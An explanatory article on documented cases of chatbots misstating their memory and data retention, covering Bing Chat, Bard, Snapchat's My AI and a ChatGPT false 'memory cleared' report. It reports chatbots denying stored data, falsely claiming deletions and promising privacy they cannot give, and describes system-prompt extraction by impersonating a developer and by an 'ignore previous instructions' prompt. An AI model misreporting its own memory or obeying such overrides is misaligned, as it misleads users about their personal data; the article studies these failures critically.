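# Documented cases of chatbots misdescribing their own memory and data retention

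## How chatbot memory works and what a chatbot can know about it

Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot keep information from a user's conversations and use some of it in later ones. Users ask the chatbots what they remember, whether they have deleted something, and who else can read the stored information. Since 2023, users, journalists and researchers have recorded false answers to these questions. Some chatbots denied having any memory while a memory feature was supplying them with old conversations. Others said they had erased information that was still stored, or promised confidentiality that the company running them did not offer.

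In an invented example of the pattern, a woman mentions to a chatbot once that she is allergic to nuts. Three weeks later, she opens a new chat and asks whether it remembers her. It replies that it does not, and that every conversation starts from scratch. She then asks for a birthday cake recipe, and the chatbot gives her one with sunflower seeds in place of almonds, "since you're allergic to nuts".

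Whether the chatbot's first answer was false depends on what "remember" means. Information about a user can be held in four places, and users can easily mistake a statement about one for a statement about all four.

### Four places where a fact can sit

A trained model is a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training on text. Chatting does not change these numbers. The context is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply: the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and anything else the service adds. Any information the model can use about a particular user is nearly always in the context.

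Product memory is a store outside the model. The service saves information from conversations there and copies some of it into the context of later ones. Saved memories are short facts in a list, which the user can usually read in the settings. Chat-history memory summarises or searches past conversations, often without an itemised list for the user to read. The company also keeps the conversations themselves on its servers, whether or not the model can see them. This is usually called retention.

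When OpenAI began testing saved memories in ChatGPT in February 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, quoted the lines of the system prompt that made them work. The model had a tool called "bio", and whatever it wrote to that tool would appear in its context in future conversations. Such a message is a tool call, a structured request by the model that makes other software act. The model did not store the notes itself; other software saved them, and the service added them to the context of later conversations.

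The chat-history memory of April 2025 needed no such note. Willison's *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, describes a detailed summary of the user's past conversations that the service keeps up to date and inserts into every new chat. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a newer version of this background process, which goes over many conversations and revises the memory as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one.

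Suppose the woman typed "Remember that I am allergic to nuts" three weeks ago. The word "remember" matters because OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless a user asked. Claude stores no health topics until the user switches on a setting for them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

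When she typed the sentence about her nut allergy, it entered the context and the company's servers, and a tool call saved a copy to product memory. The trained model did not change. Three weeks later she opened a new chat, whose context did not contain the old conversation. A service may insert what it remembers into a new chat immediately or later. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the reply. So the context may have contained nothing about her allergy when she asked whether the chatbot remembered her, and the service may have added it only when she asked for a cake. In that case, the chatbot's denial was correct about the context but wrong about product memory.

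Deletion follows the same divisions. If she deletes the old chat, the saved memory survives, with ChatGPT and Claude alike. If she deletes only the saved memory, the old chat still contains the sentence, which is why OpenAI tells users to delete both. Even then the company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The truth of three simple statements therefore changes from one moment to the next:

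| Moment | "I can see your allergy in this chat" | "My memory has nothing on your allergy" | "The company has no record of it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types the sentence and the service saves it | True | False | False |
| New chat, saved memory not yet in the context | False | False | False |
| New chat, saved memory in the context | True | False | False |
| New chat after she deletes only the old one | True once the service supplies the saved memory | False | False |
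| New chat soon after she deletes both | False | True | False while logs remain |
| New chat after the last log has gone | False | True | True, unless a model has trained on her words |

Her sentence could enter a model itself only through training. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. Language models memorise some of their training data, though a later model would probably not recite one woman's allergy. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) call reliable removal of such data an open challenge in *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of memory in five chatbots. They quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator accepted that erasing a person's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

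Retention is easy to overlook because it has no visible effect on the conversation. When ChatGPT gained chat-history memory, Search Engine Journal pointed out that OpenAI had typically been storing the conversations already, and that the change was that the chatbot could now use them. Google keeps even "temporary" Gemini chats for up to 72 hours, although they don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training, according to the company's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

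### What a model has to go on

A model's only sources of information about its own memory are the text it was trained on and its context, and both can be misleading.

Training text goes out of date. In 2024 Willison published an explanation that ChatGPT and similar systems do not remember everything users say to them, to correct a common misconception. By May 2025 he had to add that this was no longer true for paying ChatGPT users. The web holds years of such explanations that were accurate when people wrote them, and a model trained on them is likely to learn a confident but obsolete account of itself. Newer models have the same problem. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), published on 28 May, gives the end of January as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. Claude's free users got memory on 2 March, about a month after that limit, so the model's training was too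 old to cover the change reliably.

A vendor can correct this by putting the right information in the context. In the same prompt, Anthropic lists past-chat search and memory generation among the settings a user can turn on. It also tells Claude that its product knowledge ends there, that it has no access to documentation, and that it should answer product and account questions by saying it doesn't know and pointing to the support site. Claude sees only part of its tool list, which omits some of the tools for past conversations, so Anthropic instructs it to search for more tools before telling a user that a piece of context is unavailable. A model that skips this step may say it can't access old chats that it could have opened.

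Outsiders cannot read everything that goes into the context. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text. Claude answered that other blocks, including notes on the memory system, are added to the prompt depending on which features are on. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check Claude's account against the actual blocks.

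Unless the vendor supplies a tool to do so, a model cannot open the settings page, see which switches the user has flipped, or inspect the servers. When a user asks about these things, it still produces an answer, as fluent as one based on facts. This is called confabulation, which means making a plausible statement without access to the facts it describes. Benj Edwards wrote in *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), an Ars Technica article reposted by the site Creative Collaboration, that the other layers of a chatbot application may be completely opaque to the language model inside it, and that the same question about its abilities may get a different answer each time. When Willison asked ChatGPT how to opt out of the new memory, it could not tell him, and he had to work out the settings himself.

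Some of what a chatbot says about its memory is credible, because a model can copy out text that is in its context. Shortly after the April 2025 launch, Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture that included a "Half Moon Bay" sign. ChatGPT explained that he had previously mentioned being in Half Moon Bay. He later got it to print what appeared to be the summary of his past chats, which included Half Moon Bay and a good deal about pelicans. When a chatbot names a specific fact about a user that it could hardly have guessed, that is good evidence that it has the fact. A denial is much weaker evidence that it lacks the fact, because the fact could be in a store that the model cannot see.

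### When the major chatbots gained memory

A denial that was true in January may have been false by May, so the dates matter.

- ChatGPT: OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small share of users on 13 February 2024, and free users in general had them by 5 September. (The company's later history, in *Dreaming*, puts the launch in April 2024.) Chat-history memory came to Plus and Pro subscribers from 10 April 2025, and a lighter version to free users from 3 June 2025.
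- Gemini: Google introduced a list of saved information in November 2024, 9to5Google (2025) reported. Gemini Advanced subscribers could have the chatbot recall past chats from 13 February 2025, as Google's Dave Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. A setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats, on by default, began to roll out on 13 August 2025.
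- Copilot: Microsoft announced memory on 4 April 2025, in *Your AI Companion*.
- Grok: xAI launched memory as a beta in April 2025. The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses* carries the official post, dated 17 April.
- Claude: Anthropic added search of past chats in August 2025, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Memory followed for Team and Enterprise customers on 11 September and for Pro and Max subscribers from 23 October, as Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* records. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) dates its arrival for free users to 2 March 2026.

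Companies released memory features by country and by plan, so a chatbot's statement about its memory could be true for one user and false for another on the same day. Grok's memory was not available in the EU or the UK at first. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Gemini's August 2025 setting started in selected countries, with the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland to follow later. It began to reach all users in Canada only in 2026, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Defaults have also changed. Subscribers at first had to enable Claude's memory in the settings, but Anthropic now has it on by default for personal plans. Jarin and colleagues name seven services with long-term memory, and all except Mistral's turn it on unless the user opts out.

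### Four kinds of error

A chatbot makes a false denial when it says it has no memory or stored data but does. The cake exchange is an example, at least in the ordinary sense of "remember". A denial can also be partial, when a chatbot lists only some of what it has. Auditors have since measured this gap.

A chatbot makes a false deletion report when it says it has deleted something that is still stored. To delete a memory, the model has to make a tool call, and other software has to carry it out. The model can write "Done, I've erased that" whether or not it made the call and whether or not the call worked. A report can also be true of one store and false of another. ChatGPT has had separate settings for saved memories and chat history, and according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025), telling Grok to "forget" a chat does not delete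 it from the user's history. A chatbot that stops mentioning a fact has not necessarily deleted it either. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a fact without deleting the original source, so a user who chooses it may see much the same behavior as after a real deletion.

A chatbot makes a false promise of privacy when it assures a user that a conversation is confidential, but the company keeps the conversation and may read or use it. This error mostly concerns retention, which the model does not control. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of users' conversations with chatbots, has a category for messages in which the assistant misrepresents its own capabilities. It gives keeping information private as its example of a commitment that an assistant cannot plausibly honour.

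Chatbots also make the reverse error of claiming memory or data that does not exist. *MemUse* (2026), a benchmark for the use of memory in long conversations, reports one test in which the model had all the earlier turns available, yet about 24% of its replies contained hallucinated recall. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a user shared a real experience and invited the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model, which writes out a reasoning trace before its answer, made up a personal history on roughly 40% of turns. The inventions appeared about as often in the trace (39%) as in the reply (36%), so reading the trace would not have revealed a more truthful account. Neither experiment is about data storage, but they show that a chatbot's admission that it kept something can be as unfounded as a denial.

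### Four grades of evidence

A screenshot or transcript alone is the weakest evidence that a chatbot has misdescribed its memory. If genuine, it shows that the chatbot made the statement, but not that the statement was false. A later apology in which the chatbot "admits" the truth does not show this either, because it is another unverified statement by the chatbot.

The evidence is stronger when someone checks the chatbot's statements against its settings or behaviour. A user can open the list of saved memories, notice the chatbot using a fact from an old chat, or export their data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs and memory, found that users' exported files contained an entry for the "bio" tool for each update to memory, so users can compare a chatbot's claim to have saved nothing with a record of what it saved. An entry in the list of saved memories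 refutes such a claim, but an empty list does not confirm it, since OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary may omit details and that the sources under a reply may not show every factor behind it. A sign that the chatbot used saved information can also mislead, because Gemini may display the label for it by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

A controlled test removes most of the remaining doubt. A chatbot might leave the almonds out of a birthday cake by luck, or because many party recipes avoid nuts. Jarin and colleagues therefore invented users with uncommon personal details, so that a correct answer had to come from the account's own memory. They then questioned the chatbots with all memory on, with only persistent memory on, and after deleting everything. Such tests go out of date quickly because vendors change memory features every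 few months. This one describes five services as they were in June and July 2026.

The last grade of evidence is confirmation by the vendor. Some questions can be settled only this way, because only the company can see its servers and say why a reply went wrong. Vendors can confirm a claim in a help page, a published system prompt or an answer to a reporter. However, a help page describes how the product is supposed to work. An assurance that deleted memories will not affect later chats does not prove that a deleted memory had no effect on a particular user's chats. Vendors also have an interest in the answer, so their statements are most credible when they confirm something that embarrasses them.

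## Bing Chat, Bard and Snapchat's My AI in 2023

Between February and April 2023, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and Snap each gave users a false or disputed account of the data behind them. None of these cases involves modern product memory, since OpenAI did not begin testing saved memories in ChatGPT until February 2024. All three companies first responded that new or experimental chatbots make mistakes. This explains Bard's statements well and Bing's partly, but it explains My AI's poorly, because My AI apparently had the correct information in its context.

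### Bing Chat and the missing conversation

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine with technology from OpenAI. On 13 February, according to Know Your Meme's *Bing Chat / Hi Sydney*, a Reddit user called yaosio posted screenshots of a conversation with the chatbot about memory. Willison (2023) reproduced them in full in *Bing* two days later.

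Yaosio asked whether Bing could remember their conversation from the last session. Bing replied, "I store all the conversations I have with my users in my memory." It offered to recall the conversation, said it was doing so, and displayed an empty box. When yaosio pointed this out, Bing said there was a problem with its memory and that it had lost some stored conversations. It asked yaosio to remind it what they had discussed. Yaosio asked how this made it feel, and Bing said it felt "sad and scared". When yaosio explained that Bing was designed to remember nothing between sessions, Bing agreed and asked why it had to be Bing Search.

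Within a few minutes, Bing said that it stored everything, that it had lost part of what it stored, and that it had never been able to remember. Only the last claim was right, and yaosio had just told Bing this. Willison warned readers against seeing an existential crisis in the exchange. He saw it as a language model predicting what text should come next, after being trained on a lot of bad science fiction.

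Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had got Bing to print what appeared to be its system prompt by posing as an OpenAI developer. Other people obtained effectively the same text in different ways, so Bing is unlikely to have invented all of it. The text has dozens of rules about searching, tone, copyright and safety, but none about whether Bing can see earlier sessions. If that version was complete, Bing's answer to yaosio's question was a guess.

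The evidence that the exchange took place is fairly weak. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* says the newspaper could not independently verify the screenshots. Willison was reasonably confident they were real, because they fitted the other odd conversations users were reporting. When Fortune (2023) showed Microsoft some of the replies Bing had allegedly sent to users, a spokesperson did not dispute them and said the system might make mistakes during the preview.

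If the screenshots are genuine, there is much better evidence that Bing's first answer was false. Yaosio asked for the conversation and got an empty box. A temporary fault could have caused that, as Bing suggested, but Microsoft soon published a product description in which each session began with a cleared context. An outsider could have run a cleaner test by typing an invented phrase in one session, keeping it unpublished, and asking for it in the next.

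Bing's inability to remember the conversations does not show that Microsoft deleted them. Fortune wrote that the user, yaosio, pointed out that Bing's programming deletes chats once they finish, but in the screenshots yaosio said only that Bing could not remember them. Microsoft later reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, so it had kept at least enough data to calculate that share. Bing's claim that it stored every conversation was false in the sense that the model could not see past chats. The claim may have been closer to the truth about what Microsoft retained, which Bing had no way to know.

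### Web search as apparent memory

Bing Chat could not access its past conversations, but it sometimes appeared to know about them because it could search the web, where people were posting them.

When a user posts a Bing Chat conversation online, or a journalist reports on one, the search engine can find the page. If someone else then asks Bing a question that leads it to search for that page, the service adds text from the results to the context, and the model writes a reply from it. Because the page is about Bing Chat, the model describes its contents in the first person, and the reply reads like a recollection.

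Von Hagen tweeted about the system prompt he had extracted, and in his next conversation with Bing he asked what it knew about him and what it thought of him. The screen first showed two searches, one for his name and one for "Bing Chat". Bing then told him where he studied, that his Twitter account had 503 followers, and that he had recently tweeted about its rules. It called him a potential threat and said that he seemed to have hacked it.

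The details Bing gave were the sort anyone could find on a public profile, and von Hagen probably didn't mention the follower count while extracting the prompt. Without the two search lines, though, a reader could easily have concluded that Bing remembered the earlier attack. According to the extracted prompt, the model's own knowledge ended sometime in 2021 and web searches updated it, so any information Bing had about the events of February 2023 had to come from its context.

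The Reddit user mirobin gave Bing an Ars Technica article about an attack of this kind, which included screenshots and transcripts of a conversation with Bing. In the transcript mirobin posted, Bing replied that it did not remember having such a conversation. It also said that the article could be true and that someone might have hacked Bing without its knowledge. Ars Technica's report on the episode, quoted in beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, dates the post to Monday, 13 February.

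This denial was correct. Someone had held the conversation with Bing Chat, but the session with mirobin could access it only through the article. In both cases Bing had read about a past attack, but it wrote to von Hagen as though it were the victim and to mirobin as though the attack were news to it. The wording of a reply therefore does not reliably show whether a chatbot has remembered something or looked it up.

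Mirobin's earlier attempts had ended with Bing becoming hostile, so mirobin kept restarting and began each new session by describing how Bing had reacted in previous ones. After about an hour, this produced a calmer conversation. Bing had no record of the failed attempts, but mirobin's opening messages added a description of them to its context.

Near the end of the chat, Bing said that it did not know whether it had a memory, which was more accurate than the answer yaosio received. It then repeatedly asked mirobin to save the conversation by copying it, taking a screenshot or sharing it with others, and said that it wanted to remember it. One commenter concluded that Bing was trying to get users to store its memories where it could find them. Others replied that when a language model says it wants something, that is part of the fiction it is writing. The transcript supports the second reading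 better, since Bing never asked mirobin to put the chat anywhere its search could reach, and a file on mirobin's computer would have satisfied the request. Still, the commenters did identify a real effect, since posted chats could influence later ones whether or not anybody intended it.

The best-sourced case comes from the Associated Press, which vouches for its own reporter's conversation, so the case does not depend on an anonymous screenshot. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* describes how Bing began complaining to the AP reporter Matt O'Brien about past news coverage of its errors. In the AP's own account, carried by NBC DFW, Bing also adamantly denied making those errors. Bing could not see other people's chats, but it was confident about what it had done in them and disputed the news reports that described them.

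Unlike product memory, information that a chatbot finds through web search is not tied to an account, so a chat that one person publishes can turn up in a stranger's conversation. Deleting a chat in the settings does not remove copies posted elsewhere. Search results can also include other people's mistakes about what the chatbot said.

### Microsoft's explanation and the later memory features

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave the company's account of the strange replies. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers. Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company said the second problem took a lot of prompting, so most users would not run into it.

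In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a cap on Bing chats of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic. Microsoft said the context needed to be cleared at the end of each session so the model would not get confused, and pointed users to a broom icon that did this.

Neither post mentions false claims about memory, and the explanation does not fit yaosio's chat very well. The screenshots contain five messages from yaosio, which is within the new limit, and Bing made its false claim in its first reply. Yaosio may have left out an earlier part of the session, but a question about "the last session" is a natural way to start a new one. Microsoft's point about tone does help to explain what followed, when yaosio asked Bing how it felt and Bing answered in emotional language. A shorter session limits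 how far such a conversation can go, but it does not give the model any information about whether it has a memory. Microsoft could have added a sentence about that to the system prompt.

Microsoft then built some of what Bing had claimed to have. In May 2023, it announced in its release notes that Bing "now remembers the history of previous chat threads". Microsoft meant that old chats appeared in a list beside the conversation, where users could reopen, rename, export or delete them. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft now rolling out new Bing Chat features including chat history* reported that the service would save these chats for 90 days unless a user chose to keep them longer. The list was for users, and a new chat did not necessarily have access to anything in it.

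That changed with personalized answers, which Microsoft announced on 21 September. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Personalized Answers* (2023) quotes the company's example of a user who has followed a football team through Bing and later plans a trip, in which Bing could mention unprompted that the team was playing in the destination city. The feature drew on the past 90 days of chats, excluding any queries the user had deleted, according to Schwartz, in *Bing Chat rolling out personalized answers*. Users could turn it off. A claim to remember earlier conversations, which was false in February, was now partly true.

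Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot and, in April 2025, announced a fuller memory for it. According to Microsoft's current help page, which covers the August 2026 version of the app, Copilot has separate controls for saved memories, chat history and web search. Turning off saved memories does not delete those already stored. Another setting allows Copilot to use a person's activity in Bing, the Edge browser and the news site MSN. If Copilot mentions a user's favourite team, the information could have come from any of these sources. The user can switch some of them off one at a time and ask again, which nobody could do with Bing Chat in February 2023.

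### Bard and Gmail

Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, said that Google had used private data. Google said this was false.

On 21 March 2023, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, tweeted a screenshot of Bard's answer to a question about its training data. According to the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Bard listed public sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow, data from companies that had partnered with Google, and "Google's internal data", which it said included data from Google Search, Gmail and other products. Crawford asked whether anyone else was concerned. She added, in the text of the tweet published by AppleInsider, that she assumed the answer was "flat out wrong", since otherwise Google was crossing serious legal boundaries.

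Google replied the same day from its account for Google Workspace, the group of products that includes Gmail. It said that Bard was an early experiment, would make mistakes and was "not trained on Gmail data."

The screenshot is good evidence of what Bard said. Crawford posted it under her own name, and Google replied without questioning whether it was genuine. Her employer competed with Google, but she had told her readers not to believe Bard.

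It is harder to establish whether Bard was wrong, because the main evidence is Google's denial, and Google had every reason to deny the claim. The only evidence for the claim is Bard's answer, which is very weak evidence. Willison used the episode to argue that people should not trust language models to describe themselves. Training gives a model no reliable list of where its text came from. When asked for one, it can generate a list that is plausible for a Google chatbot, which might well include Google's best-known products. Bard also said in the same answer that the specific sources of its dataset were not public.

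beSpacific's *Why won’t Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained on Gmail data?* reposts a May 2023 argument from Skiff, which sold a rival email service. Skiff claimed that Google had never denied training Bard on Gmail, and had said only that it was not currently using such data to "improve" the model. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the denial in the Workspace reply. The second is a fair point about wording, since a statement about current improvements does not rule out earlier training. But Google's imprecise wording is not evidence that Bard was right, and Skiff stood to gain customers if people distrusted Gmail.

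Skiff also described research that had extracted memorised training text from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The researchers said that their method would work on any language model. They gave Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail, as an example of a model trained on sensitive, non-public data, so the idea that Google would train a language model on email was not absurd. An outsider might have looked for evidence by trying a similar method on Bard. If Bard had printed a long passage from an email that the person had written and never published, that would have been strong evidence against Google. A failed attempt would have shown little, because models memorise only part of their training data.

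Confabulation is a reasonable explanation for Bard's answer, since there is no sign that Google told Bard to mention Gmail or that Bard had access to any information about the matter. The answer was still a practical problem because Bard stated a guess as fact to people who were asking about privacy.

Six months later, in September 2023, Bard gained access to Gmail through an extension that let it retrieve information from a user's email and documents (Fortune, 2023). Google promised not to show this material to human reviewers or use it to sell targeted advertising. The extension puts text from an email into the model's context and does not train the model. A user could now correctly say that Bard read their Gmail, but this did not make the claim in Crawford's screenshot any more credible.

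### My AI and the nearest McDonald's

Snap launched My AI, a Snapchat chatbot built on OpenAI's models, for paying subscribers in February 2023. In April, it announced that it would offer the chatbot to all of Snapchat's 750 million monthly users, and many of them soon asked My AI whether it knew where they were.

On 19 April, one user posted screenshots in which My AI said it did not know the user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The tweet had more than a million views by the time Kahn and Robison (2023) reported on it for Fortune two days later, in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location*. They got similar results in their own conversations with the chatbot. According to EM360Tech, when the user confronted My AI, it claimed that the user had provided the information. That could be true if it meant the user had once allowed Snapchat to use their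 location, but it does not explain why My AI first denied knowing it.

David An, a software developer and mathematics student at the University of Illinois, told My AI to ignore its previous instructions and print the beginning of them, and it did. The text contained the user's city and local time, along with the instruction "Do not mention the user’s current location unless it’s particularly relevant to the dialogue." Yet whenever An asked My AI if it knew his location, it replied that it had no access to that information and invited him to share it.

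Bing had no old conversation to look at, and Bard had no record of its training data. But if An's text was accurate, My AI had the user's city in its context when it said that it did not know where the user was. A city is not an exact position, and My AI may have needed other software to find a nearby restaurant, but it did not say that it knew only the city.

Kahn and Robison wrote that Snap seemed to have instructed My AI to tell users that it had no access to their location. But the line they quote only tells the chatbot not to mention the location unless it is relevant, and a direct question about the location surely makes it relevant. The model may have treated an instruction not to mention the location as an instruction to deny having it. Or it may have learned a standard reply about having no access to location, which was true of many chatbots, and repeated it even though Snap had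 given it the city. The published evidence does not show which happened. As far as An's text shows, Snap did not tell the chatbot to answer honestly when a user asked about the location.

In Snap's first reply, which addressed none of this, a spokesperson told Fortune that My AI might give location-based responses if a user had let Snapchat use their location, and that an experimental chatbot could "occasionally produce incorrect answers". But An got the same incorrect denial every time he asked. A consistent wrong answer that conflicts with information in the context suggests a problem with how Snap set up or tested the product, rather than the random error its reply implied.

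Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Kahn and Robison that My AI was not lying, because lying requires intent and chatbots have none. She also thought it very reasonable to expect a chatbot to give straightforward information about its privacy settings. That expectation does not depend on intent, because a user who relied on the denial would have been misled about My AI's access to their location either way.

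On 26 April, a week after the tweet, Snap gave a fuller explanation in *An Explainer* (2023). It said that My AI collected no new location data and could access a user's location only if the user already shared it with Snapchat. Precise location sharing was off by default. For people who had turned it on, My AI could use Snapchat's data on their position and the places around them, for instance to suggest Italian restaurants from the app's map. Before first using My AI, people saw a notice that it might use information they had shared with Snapchat. Snap also said it had updated My AI to make clear when it was aware of a user's location and when it was not.

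The company did not say what had caused the denials or mention the instruction that An had found, but its explanation confirms that My AI could use the location of people who shared it with Snapchat. Together with the reporters' own tests and An's repeated questions, this makes My AI the best documented of the three cases. The change Snap announced also shows that it considered the problem fixable within days. Snap's later page, *Privacy by Product*, tells users they can ask My AI for nearby places if they have location sharing on.

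Users could partly test whether My AI had their location by asking for the nearest restaurant with location sharing on, then turning it off and asking again without naming a place in the chat. The second answer would need careful interpretation, because Snap warned that the change might take "a little time" to reach My AI. The Washington Times (2023) noted that the company did not say how long. Until the change took effect, My AI could still have the location even though the user's settings showed that sharing was off, and it would be false for My AI to deny having it.

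## ChatGPT's denials and false reports of cleared memories

In May 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to clear its memories of them. ChatGPT said it had, but the memories were still in the user's settings. The user suspected deliberate deception. There are more mundane explanations, several of which depend on how ChatGPT's memory worked at the time. The service had two kinds of memory, and deleting one left the other in place.

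### The settings and what they delete

An older OpenAI help article, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, describes separate switches for saved memories ("Reference saved memories") and chat-history memory ("Reference chat history"). It says users can delete a saved memory in the settings or by telling ChatGPT to forget it, so a request typed into a chat is an official way to delete one.

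In spring 2025, Johann Rehberger, whose investigation Willison drew on, got ChatGPT to print the memory-related parts of its context. His post *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on the blog Embrace The Red, shows saved memories in a numbered list with dates and chat-history memory in several other sections. On his main account, one of these sections held 15 notes about the kind of replies he preferred, another held eight summaries of past topics, and a third covered about 40 recent conversations, with everything he had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. Users had no page where they could read or edit these sections. Deleting every saved memory would have emptied only the list, so ChatGPT could still have had a good deal of information about the user.

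Several actions that sound alike have different effects. The table is based on the 2026 versions of two OpenAI help pages, its general page on memory and *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

| Action | What it removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | The chat, from the user's history at once and normally from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Any saved memory made from it |
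| Archive a chat | Nothing | The chat, in a separate list |
| Delete a saved memory | The entry in the list | The chat where the fact came up |
| Turn off "Reference saved memories" | No saved memories, though it also turns off "Reference chat history" | All saved memories and chats |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | What the service has derived from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
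| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the memory summary | The chats |

The last option belongs to the newer system. By 2026, OpenAI had introduced a memory summary, which ChatGPT writes and updates automatically, and was calling the itemised list "legacy saved memories". Some users could switch back to the list. Memory could also draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail, so a person who wanted to remove a fact had more places to check. If they turned memory off and later back on, ChatGPT might create new memories from chats they had kept.

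In May 2025, Willison concluded that archiving a conversation would stop it from influencing later ones. The 2026 help page lists archived chats among the places where a user should delete unwanted information, so advice from 2025 could mislead a user in 2026.

On its help page, OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, and in the June 2026 announcement the company told users who wanted more detail than the summary gives to "just chat with the model." Because OpenAI recommends this as a way to inspect the memory, a false answer is more serious than an ordinary factual mistake.

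### The LessWrong report of 18 May 2025

d_el_ez (2025), in *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't*, described the episode on LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about the risks of AI. When the user asked ChatGPT to clear its memories, the interface indicated that it had made a call to the memory tool. ChatGPT then reported that the memories were gone. The user asked for a list of what it remembered, and it listed nothing.

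After more questions, ChatGPT gave 11 examples of memories it "might collect" about someone. Seven of them matched its real memories of the user, who then opened the settings and found that ChatGPT had deleted none of the entries. In a new chat, ChatGPT correctly reported that it had a number of memories. It also told the user, "you cleared your memories on 5/17," though d_el_ez does not specify in which chat.

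The user checked the settings and found the entries still there, which is better evidence than a transcript alone. The 11 examples could not have shown this by themselves, because the service may have copied the memories into the context before the user asked ChatGPT to clear them, and that copy could have remained even if the deletion had worked.

The seven matches are stronger evidence if the memories were specific, such as the name of a small employer, than if they would fit many people, such as a preference for short answers. If each example had a one-in-five chance of fitting the user by luck, independently of the others, seven or more of the 11 would fit in about one list in 500. If the chance were one in two, this would happen in more than a quarter of lists. The user could have estimated the chance by asking the same questions on a new account with no memories and counting how many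 of its examples fitted.

One commenter, ChristianKl, pointed out that outsiders would find the case hard to judge without the chat log. Another, RogerDearnaley, who had worked on a similar memory feature at the AI search company You.com, asked whether the user had cleared or disabled both kinds of memory.

d_el_ez tried again with saved memories on and chat history off. ChatGPT again claimed to have no memories, but it mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech". The user thought this too specific to be a stock example, while adding that climate tech was not exactly their field. They then turned memory off and on again. This time ChatGPT said it had no memories and behaved accordingly, even in new chats on other subjects. The user suspected slow updating or a caching bug, meaning that the service might have been using an outdated copy of the data. They called the attempts noisy and said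 that someone else would need to reproduce the behaviour.

The retries are weak evidence about the original episode because the settings were different and the results varied. But they suggest that the memory switch did not reliably determine what reached the model, since ChatGPT behaved as if it had no memory in the last attempt, when memory was on.

### A failed deletion or a deliberate lie?

The memory action in the interface shows that ChatGPT used the memory tool, but not that it requested a deletion. The published instructions for the "bio" tool, which OpenAI gave ChatGPT when it began testing memory in February 2024, explain how to write a note but do not mention deletion. If the instructions were similar in May 2025, ChatGPT may have responded to the request by saving a new note, such as "User cleared their memories on 17 May". The interface would then have shown a memory action even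 though the old entries remained. Such a note would also explain the remark about 5/17, but it should have appeared in the settings, and the user does not mention seeing one.

Alternatively, ChatGPT may have sent a real request to delete the memories that failed. Deletion by chat did work for some people. In *Request to Restore Lost Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that a single command deleted all their memories without saving them in a combined entry. According to RogerDearnaley, You.com's chatbot could not clear all of a user's memories, so any claim by it to have done so would have been false. Users had to clear them in the settings.

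A failed or mistaken tool call explains why the entries were still in the settings and why ChatGPT described its memory correctly in the new chat. It does not explain the empty list, since the memories were probably still in the context when the user asked for them.

The LessWrong commenter Knight Lee offered a good explanation for why ChatGPT listed no memories but then gave seven correct examples of possible ones. A language model predicts how a conversation will continue, and once the assistant has said that its memories are gone, the natural reply to "What do you remember?" is "Nothing". When ChatGPT later gave examples of possible memories, it no longer had to be consistent with that claim. It only had to write plausible memories, and it could draw on the real ones in its context.

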